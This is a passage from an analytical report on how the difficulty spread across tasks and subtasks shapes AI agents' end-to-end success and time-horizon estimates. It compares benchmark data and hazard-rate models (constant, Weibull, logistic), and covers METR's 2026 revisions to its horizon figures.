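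A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and used it to compute marginal horizons. For recent leading models, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, whereas the re-analysis had put them at a tenth as long. The statistician suspected that the re-analysis had mistaken errors in estimated human times for differences in difficulty. The author accepted this as plausible and said that, with the public data, estimates of 80% horizons depended heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The claim of a tenfold overstatement is therefore unreliable. The finding that equally long tasks differ in difficulty is better supported, although noise in the human times makes the spread look wider than it is.

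### Hard places inside multi-step work

Failures in long tasks can be very concentrated in one part of the task. In the nine *APIFlow-Bench* worlds where at least some models passed the 20-subtask chains, agents failed 219 of 855 runs. Wan and colleagues found that in 169 of those failures, the agent had put the simulated services into the correct final state and only the answer it delivered was wrong, for example because it contained a wrong value or left out a required field.

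Two worlds produced 167 of these 169 failures. Agents passed the full chain 4% of the time in one of them and 18% in the other, but about 92% of the time across the remaining seven (the 92% is this report's own calculation). The overall success rate of 74% describes none of the nine worlds well. Chain length can't explain the difference, because all nine chains had 20 subtasks. The strict answer format may explain part of the difficulty, since the grader rejected a correct number if the agent put it in a sentence instead of the proper field.

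Results on network administration are similarly uneven. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in four scaffolds on ten types of question about six simulated computer networks. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 24,000 runs. The best setup that could run on ordinary hardware used Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, and answered 88% of questions correctly.

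Its failures were concentrated in a few pairs of question and network. When asked to list all the subnets (the separate address ranges in a network), it failed every time on the simplest network and on the most complex one, but succeeded on three others. It could usually trace the path between two machines, but on one network it succeeded only 10% of the time. Neither the question nor the size of the network was enough to predict failure.

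The researchers' own difficulty labels were also poor predictors. They labelled three question types "hard", but capable models correctly answered one of them, about name server security, 98% to 100% of the time, while most of the smaller models got the subnet question right less than 20% of the time. Among the "easy" questions, Llama 3.1 correctly identified the devices with the most addresses only 10% of the time. Someone designing a job for an agent may therefore misjudge which part will cause trouble.

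The scaffold also affects success rates. When Frigo and colleagues let Ministral 3 plan its own search for information instead of giving it every configuration file at once, its success rate rose from 43% to 88%. The same change lowered Llama 3.1's success rate from 34% to 11%, because it usually stopped without calling any tools.

A small change to a system can turn a hard subtask into an easy one. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also reports results from a real robot making coffee, including two steps in which it had to pick up and move the filter. After a failed grasp, the robot's ordinary control model succeeded in 14 of 100 retries on one step and 8 of 100 on the other. With a small added module that used the history of the failure, the successes rose to 94 and 82.

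### Which shape fits the evidence?

All of these results show that tasks differ substantially in difficulty, but they show less clearly how that difficulty is distributed. It could follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with most tasks near the middle and equal numbers ten times harder and ten times easier than the middle. It could have a heavy tail, with many more extremely hard tasks than a bell curve would predict. Or tasks could fall into two clusters, those the agent can do and those it can't.

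In METR's data, an agent's attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Two clusters could produce this pattern, but so could a single wide bell curve, as the first table in this section shows. The household robot results don't show strong clustering either. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, ten runs of each task would produce on average about 9 tasks with ten successes, 9 with none and 82 with mixed results (own arithmetic). The actual numbers were 11, 12 and 77.

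Clusters are more plausible where success depends on a single piece of information. When Wan and colleagues built their benchmark, they tried to make subtasks harder by adding obstacles. The test model still succeeded if it could discover how to get past them, but its success rate dropped to zero if it couldn't. In the accounts job, deciding which price increases to accept would be impossible if one of the contracts were missing.

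A heavy tail and a wide bell curve are hard to tell apart. In the Rasch model, a power law in success rates means that the number of tasks falls by a constant factor with each additional unit of difficulty. If b is 0.5, each unit has 61% as many tasks as the last. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the decline steepens, with 59% as many tasks remaining from 8 to 9 units above the average and 36% from 16 to 17. The rates of decline are nearly identical at 8 units and clearly different at 16, but an agent of average ability would succeed at a task of difficulty 16 about once in nine million attempts (own arithmetic), so the difference is hard to observe.

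Agent benchmarks can't detect success rates anywhere near that low. An agent that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26%, and one that fails all eight, the usual number in METR's tests, could have a rate as high as 31% (own arithmetic, 95% confidence limits). Eight or ten attempts therefore can't distinguish tasks an agent can never do from ones it would complete one time in five.

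The evidence therefore supports the view that difficulty varies widely, and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable first approximation. The data that Schaeffer and colleagues analysed are direct evidence of a heavy tail, but only for older models on short problems. The shape of the tail is still unknown for current agents on long tasks. The assumed shape matters most for predictions of very high reliability, because they depend on the rare tasks that these tests measure worst.

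### How benchmarks distort the spread

The tasks in a benchmark aren't a random sample of the work that people want done. Designers try to include a range of difficulties and to avoid problems that are too easy or too hard, so the spread of difficulty in a benchmark reflects their choices as well as the nature of the work. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain their power laws. Researchers may also pay more attention to results that form a striking pattern.

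Some designers remove hard tasks deliberately. When Wan and colleagues' test model failed a subtask too often, another model rewrote the subtask. If repairs and a replacement also failed, the team ended that world's storyline early, which is why two of the 13 worlds are shorter than the rest. This screening removes faulty subtasks, but also sound ones that were too hard for the test model. The 92.9% average on single subtasks is therefore partly a result of the screening, which an office can't apply to steps it has to complete, such as the contract decision in its accounts.

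Faulty graders make tasks look either harder or easier than they are. All models failed the same 18 of the 226 chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, and the instructions for all 18 left out steps that the grader checked. Wan and colleagues leave open whether these omissions or the models' limits caused the failures, but excluding the 18 chains raises average success across chains of all lengths from 77% to 84%. Frigo and colleagues also say that some of their isolated failures may have come from how their software compared answers with the correct ones.

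Other errors make tasks look easier than they are. A reviewer tried to defeat the *APIFlow-Bench* grader by looking for wrong answers it accepted and correct solutions it rejected, and found six such faults, which the team fixed. In *RideWay*, a panel of three language models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A person rechecked 75 attempts and disagreed with the panel on seven, all by models that Han and colleagues had placed in the two weakest of four capability groups. Such mistakes can change how difficult a task appears for some models but not others.

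Faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have graders that reject every answer, an agent that fails 5% of the sound tasks will fail about 10% of all tasks, and about half of its failures will come from the faulty graders. A better agent that fails only 1% of the sound tasks will fail about 6% of all tasks, and 84% of its failures will come from the faulty graders (own arithmetic). The tasks that seem extremely hard may then be mostly broken ones.

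Very few of these studies measure the difficulty of subtasks directly. Wan and colleagues did, with a total of 95 attempts across all models at each of 241 single subtasks. One subtask, which no model ever solved, accounted for 0.4% of the attempts but about 6% of the failures (own arithmetic).

The finance office would need similar tests to find the weak points in the accounts job, with more than a handful of attempts per subtask. In 200 attempts at a subtask, an agent that is right 95% of the time would make about ten errors and one that is right 99% of the time would make about two, which is enough of a difference to tell them apart. Testing all 20 subtasks this way would take 4,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

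## What does a spread of difficulty do to end-to-end success?

If every long task contains a few hard steps, an agent completes fewer tasks than its average step success rate suggests. It completes more if most of the hard steps are in a few tasks. In the calculations below, steps fail independently but with different probabilities.

### A few hard steps in every task

Suppose the finance office tests the agent on each of the 20 subtasks in the accounts job. The agent gets each of 18 subtasks right 99% of the time, but it gets the other two, the contract decision and the explanation of the largest change, right only 60% of the time each. Its average success rate per subtask is 95.1%. An agent with that rate on every subtask would close the accounts correctly in 37% of attempts, but this one succeeds in only 30% (0.99¹⁸ × 0.6², own arithmetic).

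If two steps have success rates of p + d and p − d, their average is p, but the agent gets both right at a rate of p² − d², which is d² lower than if both steps had rate p. Rates of 99% and 91% give 90.1%, only slightly below the 90.3% for two steps at 95%. Larger gaps reduce success much more. If 19 subtasks were perfect and the last one succeeded 2% of the time, the average would still be 95.1%, but the agent would complete the task only 2% of the time. If all 20 subtasks had that average rate, it would succeed 37% of the time, which is the upper limit for a 20-step task with that average.

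The office gains much more by improving the hard subtasks than the easy ones (own arithmetic):

| Change | Average step rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 30% |
| Raise the 18 easy subtasks to 99.9% | 95.9% | 35% |
| Raise the 18 easy subtasks to 100% | 96.0% | 36% |
| Raise the two hard subtasks to 90% | 98.1% | 68% |

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this kind of unevenness in a puzzle whose moves look much alike. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces in each block, the solution takes 168 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call, much as Meyerson and colleagues did with the Towers of Hanoi. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error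 rate did not exceed 8% on any move.

This difference explains why voting worked so well on one puzzle and not on the other. Voting raised o4-mini's success at Checkers Jumping from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces per block, but with 12 pieces, success with voting was only 16%. If a model always makes the same mistake when it gets a move wrong, requiring a three-vote lead can lower its success on that move from 40% to 23% (own arithmetic).

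Pushkin and Abbé raised success with 12 pieces to 56% by handling the hard moves differently. When repeated answers disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then took a vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones, which helps overall when the hardest moves cause most of the failures.

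The hard moves also differed from model to model. The Rasch model can't represent this, because it gives each step one difficulty for all models. In the finance office, tests of one agent may therefore not show where another will fail, but a different model might be able to take over the contract decision.

### Hard steps gathered in a few tasks

Suppose instead that difficulty varies between tasks but not within them. An agent gets every step right on half of all tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, so it averages 95% per step. On 20-step tasks, its average success rate is (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or 56%, compared with 36% for an agent that gets 95% of steps right on every task (own arithmetic). The first agent fails most of the difficult tasks, but it completes at least half of all tasks, however long they are.

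The same steps can produce either effect. Take a large pool in which 90% of steps succeed 99% of the time and 10% succeed 60% of the time, and make 20-step tasks from it (own arithmetic):

| Where the hard steps go | Average success |
|---|---|
| Two in every task | 30% |
| Into tasks at random | 37% |
| All into one-tenth of the tasks | 74% |

Raising the average step success rate to the 20th power gives 37%, which is correct only if the hard steps occur at random. An office that knows only its average rate can't tell which row applies to it.

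### Why failure seems to become less likely as tasks get longer

Analysts usually estimate an agent's hazard rate by comparing its success on shorter and longer tasks. If the tasks differ in difficulty, this estimate falls with length even if no run becomes safer as it goes on. The table uses the example in which half of all tasks are perfect and half have a 10% chance of failure at every step (own arithmetic):

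| Steps completed | Average success so far | Share of successes that come from perfect tasks | Measured chance of failing at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 56% | 89% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 51% | 99% | 0.15% |

At each step, the chance of failure is zero on some tasks and 10% on the others. The average chance of failure falls over later steps because the agent has already failed most of the difficult tasks, so nearly all the remaining attempts are on tasks it cannot fail.

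Demographers face the same problem when they study death rates in old age, because the frailest people tend to die first. According to *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, a popular approach is to assume that people's risks follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities, because it leads to simple formulas. Applied to AI tasks, the assumption is that each task has its own constant hazard rate λ, so an agent completes it with probability e^(−λt). If the rates have an average of m, and c is their variance divided by m², then:

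average success = (1 + c × m × t)^(−1/c)

measured hazard rate = m / (1 + c × m × t)

When c is close to zero, all tasks are equally risky and success falls exponentially, as in Ord's original model. When c is 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + mt), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/m. The table shows average success for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours (own arithmetic):

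| Human time | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 11% | 20% |

Differences between tasks can therefore explain why the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was wider than Ord's exponential curve predicts. The gamma formula makes the 50% horizon four times the 80% horizon when c is 1 and six times when c is about 2.4 (own arithmetic), which matches the range Kwa and colleagues found. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice, and nobody has shown that it describes AI tasks. But according to the demographic study, Abbring and van den Berg proved that, in many such models, the survivors' risks approach a gamma distribution over time even if the original risks followed a different distribution.

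Ord raised the possibility of mixed hazard rates in a footnote to his 2025 essay. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he gave up the constant rate but interpreted the decline in newly fitted curves as happening during a task. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why such curves can't support that interpretation. Any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even from tasks whose hazard rates rise as they go on.

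This distinction affects whether to divide a long job among several agents. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a long plan this way is strictly worse than having one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at a high rate of failure. Suppose an agent's success follows METR's curve with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, so it completes 50% of two-hour jobs and 33% of four-hour jobs. If its hazard rate really falls during a job, handing a four-hour job to a fresh agent after two hours lowers success to 25% (50% × 50%). If the curve instead comes from a mixture of easy and difficult jobs, each with a constant hazard rate, success stays at 33% after the handover (own arithmetic).

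### The hardest subtask in a longer task

The gamma formula assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of hazard rates. Longer tasks might instead fail more often because they contain harder subtasks. In the simplest version, each task is a random selection of subtasks, and the agent always completes subtasks up to a certain difficulty and never completes harder ones. A longer task is then more likely to include a subtask the agent can't complete.

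Let a be the agent's ability, and suppose that the share of subtasks harder than a is a^(−k). This is a power law, and a larger k means a thinner tail. Difficulty here is on a scale of ratios, whose logarithm corresponds to the units of the Rasch model. The agent completes a task of n subtasks only if all of them are within reach:

average success = (1 − a^(−k))^n

50% length ≈ ln(2) × a^k

With k = 2, the hardest subtask has a difficulty above about 5.4 in half of 20-subtask tasks, and above 17 in half of 200-subtask tasks. For an agent with an ability of 10, 1% of subtasks are too hard, so its 50% length is about 69 subtasks. If its ability doubles to 20, only 0.25% are too hard and its 50% length rises to about 277 (own arithmetic).

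Each doubling of ability multiplies the length by 2^k. If ability doubles every year, the length doubles every 12 months when k is 1, every six months when k is 2 and every four months when k is 3. Exponential growth in ability thus gives exponential growth in length. Length grows faster when the tail is thinner, because each gain in ability removes a larger fraction of the subtasks still out of reach.

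If difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the tail becomes thinner the further out one goes, so growth accelerates. The table compares a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 4 Rasch units with a power law that agrees with it in the first two rows (own arithmetic):

| Ability, in Rasch units above average difficulty | 50% length under the power law | 50% length under the bell curve |
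|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 subtasks | 4 subtasks |
| 8 | 30 subtasks | 30 subtasks |
| 12 | 226 subtasks | 513 subtasks |
| 16 | 1,700 subtasks | 21,900 subtasks |

The first two rows aren't enough to tell the two distributions apart, but their forecasts differ 13-fold by the last row. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) fits a power law to METR's tasks of more than four hours, but that power law describes task length, so we can't use it to set k in this model.

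It is also uncertain whether longer tasks contain harder subtasks. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants, compared eight models on 120 tasks of six kinds. It measured a task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution rather than the number the agent took, because a failing agent may repeat actions until it reaches the limit. Success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and kind of task. But the longer tasks may also have required more searching or stricter safety precautions, so the result is consistent both with small risks accumulating over more steps and with the hardest subtask being harder in longer tasks.

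On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took more steps on tasks that people expected to take longer, but they struggled with 44% of the tasks people considered easy, compared with 76% of those considered hard. A short desktop task can evidently include something very hard for an agent, such as reading a cluttered screen. Outside software work, the time a task takes a person may therefore be a poor guide to how hard its hardest subtask is for an agent.

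### Theories of growing horizons

A rival explanation of growing horizons does not depend on differences in difficulty. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) start from the independent-step model, in which the horizon roughly doubles whenever the error rate per step halves. They argue that error rates fall as a power law in computing power. Since developers have increased their computing power exponentially, the error rate should fall exponentially over time and the horizon should rise exponentially.

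The explanation fits the shape of the trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate from a well-known scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. For horizons to double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, compute would have to grow 90-fold every seven months, or about 2,200-fold a year (own arithmetic). That rate is unrealistic even if better algorithms count as extra compute. Agents' step errors must therefore have fallen much faster than this scaling law implies, perhaps because developers now train models specifically to use tools and complete tasks.

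Both theories give the 50% length as ln(2) divided by a single quantity. In the theory of Fogelson and colleagues, that quantity is the chance of a slip at each step, and in the hardest-step model it is the share of subtasks that are out of reach. A steady exponential decline in either quantity produces the same trend in horizons, so we can't tell from the trend alone which one is falling.

The out-of-reach share could also shrink because training covers more kinds of subtask, without any increase in general ability. Horizons would then depend on how much relevant training data developers collect for each kind of work. An agent trained on millions of programming problems might improve little at deciding which price increases a supplier contract allows.

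*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's time horizons mix the effects of difficulty and random slips. One of METR's three-second tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading program 30 times as fast. The longer task has more steps and requires much more skill. According to the post, horizons should grow roughly exponentially if slips are the main obstacle, but if difficulty is, they should at some point grow faster, until slips become the limit.

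If each step has a chance s of being out of reach and a chance q of a random slip, the 50% length is about ln(2)/(s + q). If q stays at 0.1% while s falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, the length rises from 63 steps to 347 and then to 630, but it cannot exceed 693 however small s becomes (own arithmetic). A trend driven by growing ability would therefore flatten unless slips also became rarer.

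Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on this question. The post describes a model by the forecasting group AI Futures with a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter from 0.92 (each doubling is slightly easier) to 1 (all doublings are equally hard) moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

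*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another LessWrong post, considers the argument that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks takes a bigger jump in skill than going from one week to ten weeks. The bell curve produces this pattern. Raising the 50% length from 10 subtasks to 100 takes 3.9 more units of ability, from 100 to 1,000 takes 2.9, and from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 2.5 (own arithmetic). Under a power law, each tenfold increase would take roughly the same gain in ability.

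According to the post, the argument is plausible but may rest on experience with people. Employers give job candidates a week-long trial because people who do well in it usually do well at the job. AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. Long benchmark tasks also resemble work trials more than real projects, so a measured horizon of a week may not mean that an agent can do a week of real work.

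### What data would separate the explanations?

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can show whether failures come from slips or from subtasks that are out of reach. If slips cause all the failures and each task has a constant hazard rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task four times in a row as it is to complete one four-hour task with the same hazard rate. The 50% horizon for pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed, should then be a quarter of the single-attempt horizon. If out-of-reach subtasks cause all the failures, repeating a task never changes the result, and the two horizons should be equal.

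The measured ratio lies between these extremes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the pass^4 horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If both causes grow in proportion to a task's length, the ratio is 1 + 3f, where f is the share of the hazard rate that comes from slips. A ratio of 2.35 then implies that slips account for 45% of the hazard rate and out-of-reach subtasks for the other 55% (own arithmetic). This estimate is rough because some subtasks are neither impossible nor nearly certain for an agent.

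Zhao's test compares the chance of two successes with the chance of one, to see whether hazard rates change within tasks. Zhao found no sign that they fall, and results for five leading models in METR's older dataset suggested that they rise. But that result disappeared in the newer dataset when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured. Even where hazard rates do seem to rise, the reason could be that the risk of failure grows during a run, or that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than its human time. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because each task appears at only one length.

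To tell whether slips or hard subtasks cause most failures, researchers would need versions of the same task at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark, HORIZON, that lengthens tasks by inserting subtasks that even an ideal agent couldn't skip. For example, it may extend a database task by adding two or three filtering operations. If slips cause most failures, success should fall a little with every addition. If hard subtasks do, easy additions should have almost no effect, while a single hard one could make nearly every attempt fail. Researchers would also have to test the added subtasks separately and allow for the extra work of tracking more goals at once.

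Researchers could test whether the hardest-step model explains growth in the 50% length by giving successive AI models the same large set of subtasks. If the 50% length quadruples, the share of subtasks that are out of reach should fall to about a quarter. Existing sets are too small for this test. *APIFlow-Bench* has 241 single subtasks, so the smallest nonzero share it can measure is one in 241, which corresponds to a 50% length of about 167 subtasks (own arithmetic). Researchers would need well over 14,000 subtasks to test agents with a 50% length of 10,000, because only about one subtask in 14,000 would be out of reach for those agents.

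## How does success fall as tasks get longer in human time?

METR's results show how an agent's average success falls as tasks take people longer, but they can't show why it fails at long tasks. Analysts have mainly used three curves to describe the fall: Ord's constant hazard rate, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve. The Weibull and logistic curves give almost the same success rates for tasks that take a person between ten minutes and a working day, but they can differ widely on the task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time.

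### Three curves

In each formula, t is the human time of a task and h is the 50% horizon:

constant hazard: success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Weibull: success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

logistic: success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, h. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients and machines last, adds a shape parameter, k. If k is 1, the two curves are identical. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Statisticians usually write the formula as e^(−(λt)^k), where λ sets the overall level of the hazard. The version above is the same curve with h in place of λ.

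The Weibull hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). With k = 0.6, each doubling of human time lowers the rate by 24% (own arithmetic). The hazard rate for METR's curve is (b/t) × (1 − success). It falls throughout the task if b is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if b is greater than 1.

The table shows how k changes the Weibull curve when the 50% horizon is two hours (own arithmetic):

| Human time | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
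|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| 10 minutes | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k means more successes on tasks longer than the horizon and fewer on shorter ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on which tasks matter.

### Why Ord gave up the constant hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model. He estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He pointed out that a better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

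Newer models improved on older ones almost entirely through changes in λ, while k stayed near 0.6 with little trend. If that continues, an agent's 50%, 80% and 99% horizons will all grow at the same rate, but the 99% horizon is much further behind the 50% horizon than Ord first thought. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 1,160 times the 99% horizon, compared with 69 times under a constant hazard rate. If horizons doubled every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about six years after reaching 50%, rather than the four years Ord originally estimated. If horizons doubled every four months, the delay would be about three and a half years (own arithmetic).

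A k below 1 doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, because a mix of easy and difficult tasks produces the same falling curve. The cause doesn't matter for predicting average success at a given task length, provided the new tasks have the same mix of difficulty as the old ones.

The human value of 0.37 also needs caution. The last column of the table implies that a professional with a two-hour horizon fails one in nine one-minute tasks, which is hard to believe of people doing work they care about. METR noted in January 2026 that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and such failures would flatten the human curve.

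Claude Opus 4.5 had an unusually long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, the pattern that a lower k, closer to that of humans, would produce. Yet Hamilton's fit gave it about the same k as other models and a λ similar to that of humans. Ord did not know why, and suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy to tell.

### Three answers for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to fix the Weibull and logistic curves, giving k = 0.48 and b = 0.58. The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it can match the first figure but not the second. The three curves then give these success rates (own arithmetic):

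| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 95% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 87% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 72% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 29% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 15% | 22% |

The constant-hazard curve fails here, because it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The other two curves differ by at most four percentage points for tasks from one minute to 16 hours long. To tell them apart, researchers would need many tasks that take several days, or a great many attempts at very easy tasks.

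The 99% horizon is about 4 minutes under a constant hazard rate, 7 seconds under the logistic curve and 2.5 seconds under the Weibull curve (own arithmetic). These figures are extrapolations and too unreliable to plan around. METR's shortest tasks take people about a second, but they are small, simple exercises, and there are too few of them to show whether an agent fails 1% or 2% of the time. On a seven-second task, the logistic curve predicts 99.0% success and the Weibull curve 98.4%.

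In this calculation the Weibull horizon is about a third of the logistic one, because both curves pass through the same two points. Curves fitted to all of a model's attempts can disagree on the 80% horizon, which can make the gap much wider. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is one-twentieth of that from the logistic fit. The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better overall, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he had found it more plausible before looking at the data. His main conclusion was that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

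### Easy tasks that flatten the curve

The 80% horizon used to set two of these curves is less certain than it looks. METR reads it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so results on long tasks can change it.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The logistic curve through those points has a slope of 1 and an 80% horizon of one hour. If the agent improves until it succeeds on 20% of 32-hour tasks, with no change at four hours, the slope drops to 0.67 and the 80% horizon to 30 minutes (own arithmetic), even though the agent has not become worse at any task. A few unexpected successes on METR's longest tasks could therefore explain why Opus 4.5 has a long 50% horizon but a mediocre 80% horizon.

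Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises a curve for any failure to which it assigned a very low probability. A few stray failures on one-minute tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower. In its March 2026 note, METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model, about 12 hours. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

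The two horizons before and after the change imply a slope of about 0.6 on the real data and about 0.9 on the altered data. The shallower curve predicts failure on 2% of one-minute tasks, and the steeper one on only 0.3%. For 16-hour tasks, the shallower curve predicts 46% success and the steeper one 37% (own arithmetic). Since the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little evidence from long tasks to correct a slope that is too shallow.

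Until March 2026, METR's software also made the slopes too shallow by mistake, because it included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty lowered most 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Which curve predicts best?

The March note compares METR's curve with about ten alternatives. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. Another uses a curve with much thicker tails, and a third is the Weibull. Several others assume no formula and smooth the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. The choice of method mattered less for older models, whose horizons lie well inside the range of task lengths.

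The analyst compared the methods' predictions using cross-validation, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and family, the analyst fitted the curve without that family and then predicted how the model would do on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic curve and one of the smoothing methods came next and did about equally well, so the test gives no basis for choosing between the Weibull and the ordinary logistic.

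Nguyen and Fithian also found, in their own cross-validation, that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. They improved on it further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time, in the same pattern for every model. METR had tried equally flexible curves without success. Nguyen and Fithian think the attempt failed because METR fitted a separate pattern to each model, which requires far more data.

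If one slope fits all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about a model. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for Opus 4.5 in METR's original figures was 10.7. Ord's puzzle may have little to do with Opus 4.5 itself, since noise in one model's slope could easily produce a ratio that large.

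The 99% horizon is even more sensitive to the slope. Keeping Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but using the shared slope of about 0.84 raises its 99% horizon under the logistic formula from 7 seconds to 72 seconds (own arithmetic). This is a larger change than switching from the logistic curve to the Weibull made in the earlier calculation.

### Errors in the human times

The human times on the horizontal axis are also rough. The March note estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks have a time supplied by an expert instead of a usable timing. Most of the longer tasks are in that group.

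Errors in the recorded task lengths bias both horizons. The tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than recorded, on average, because a task is more likely to reach the top of the list if its length was overestimated. This exaggerates the 50% horizon of models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the set. The 80% horizon is biased downward, because some tasks recorded as short really take much longer, and an agent that fails them seems unreliable at short tasks.

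The analyst tried two corrections. The first counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. For the second, the analyst added increasing amounts of artificial error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated the trend back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but according to the note, the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

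The choice of tasks makes at least as much difference. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

The table collects these results for Opus 4.6. The 80% figures in the first and last rows, and both figures for the shared slope, are own calculations from the adjustments in the March note:

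| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | more than 2 hours |
| One slope for all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 51 minutes |

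Every alternative gives a lower 50% horizon, so 12 hours is probably too high. All of them remain inside METR's very wide confidence interval, which for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

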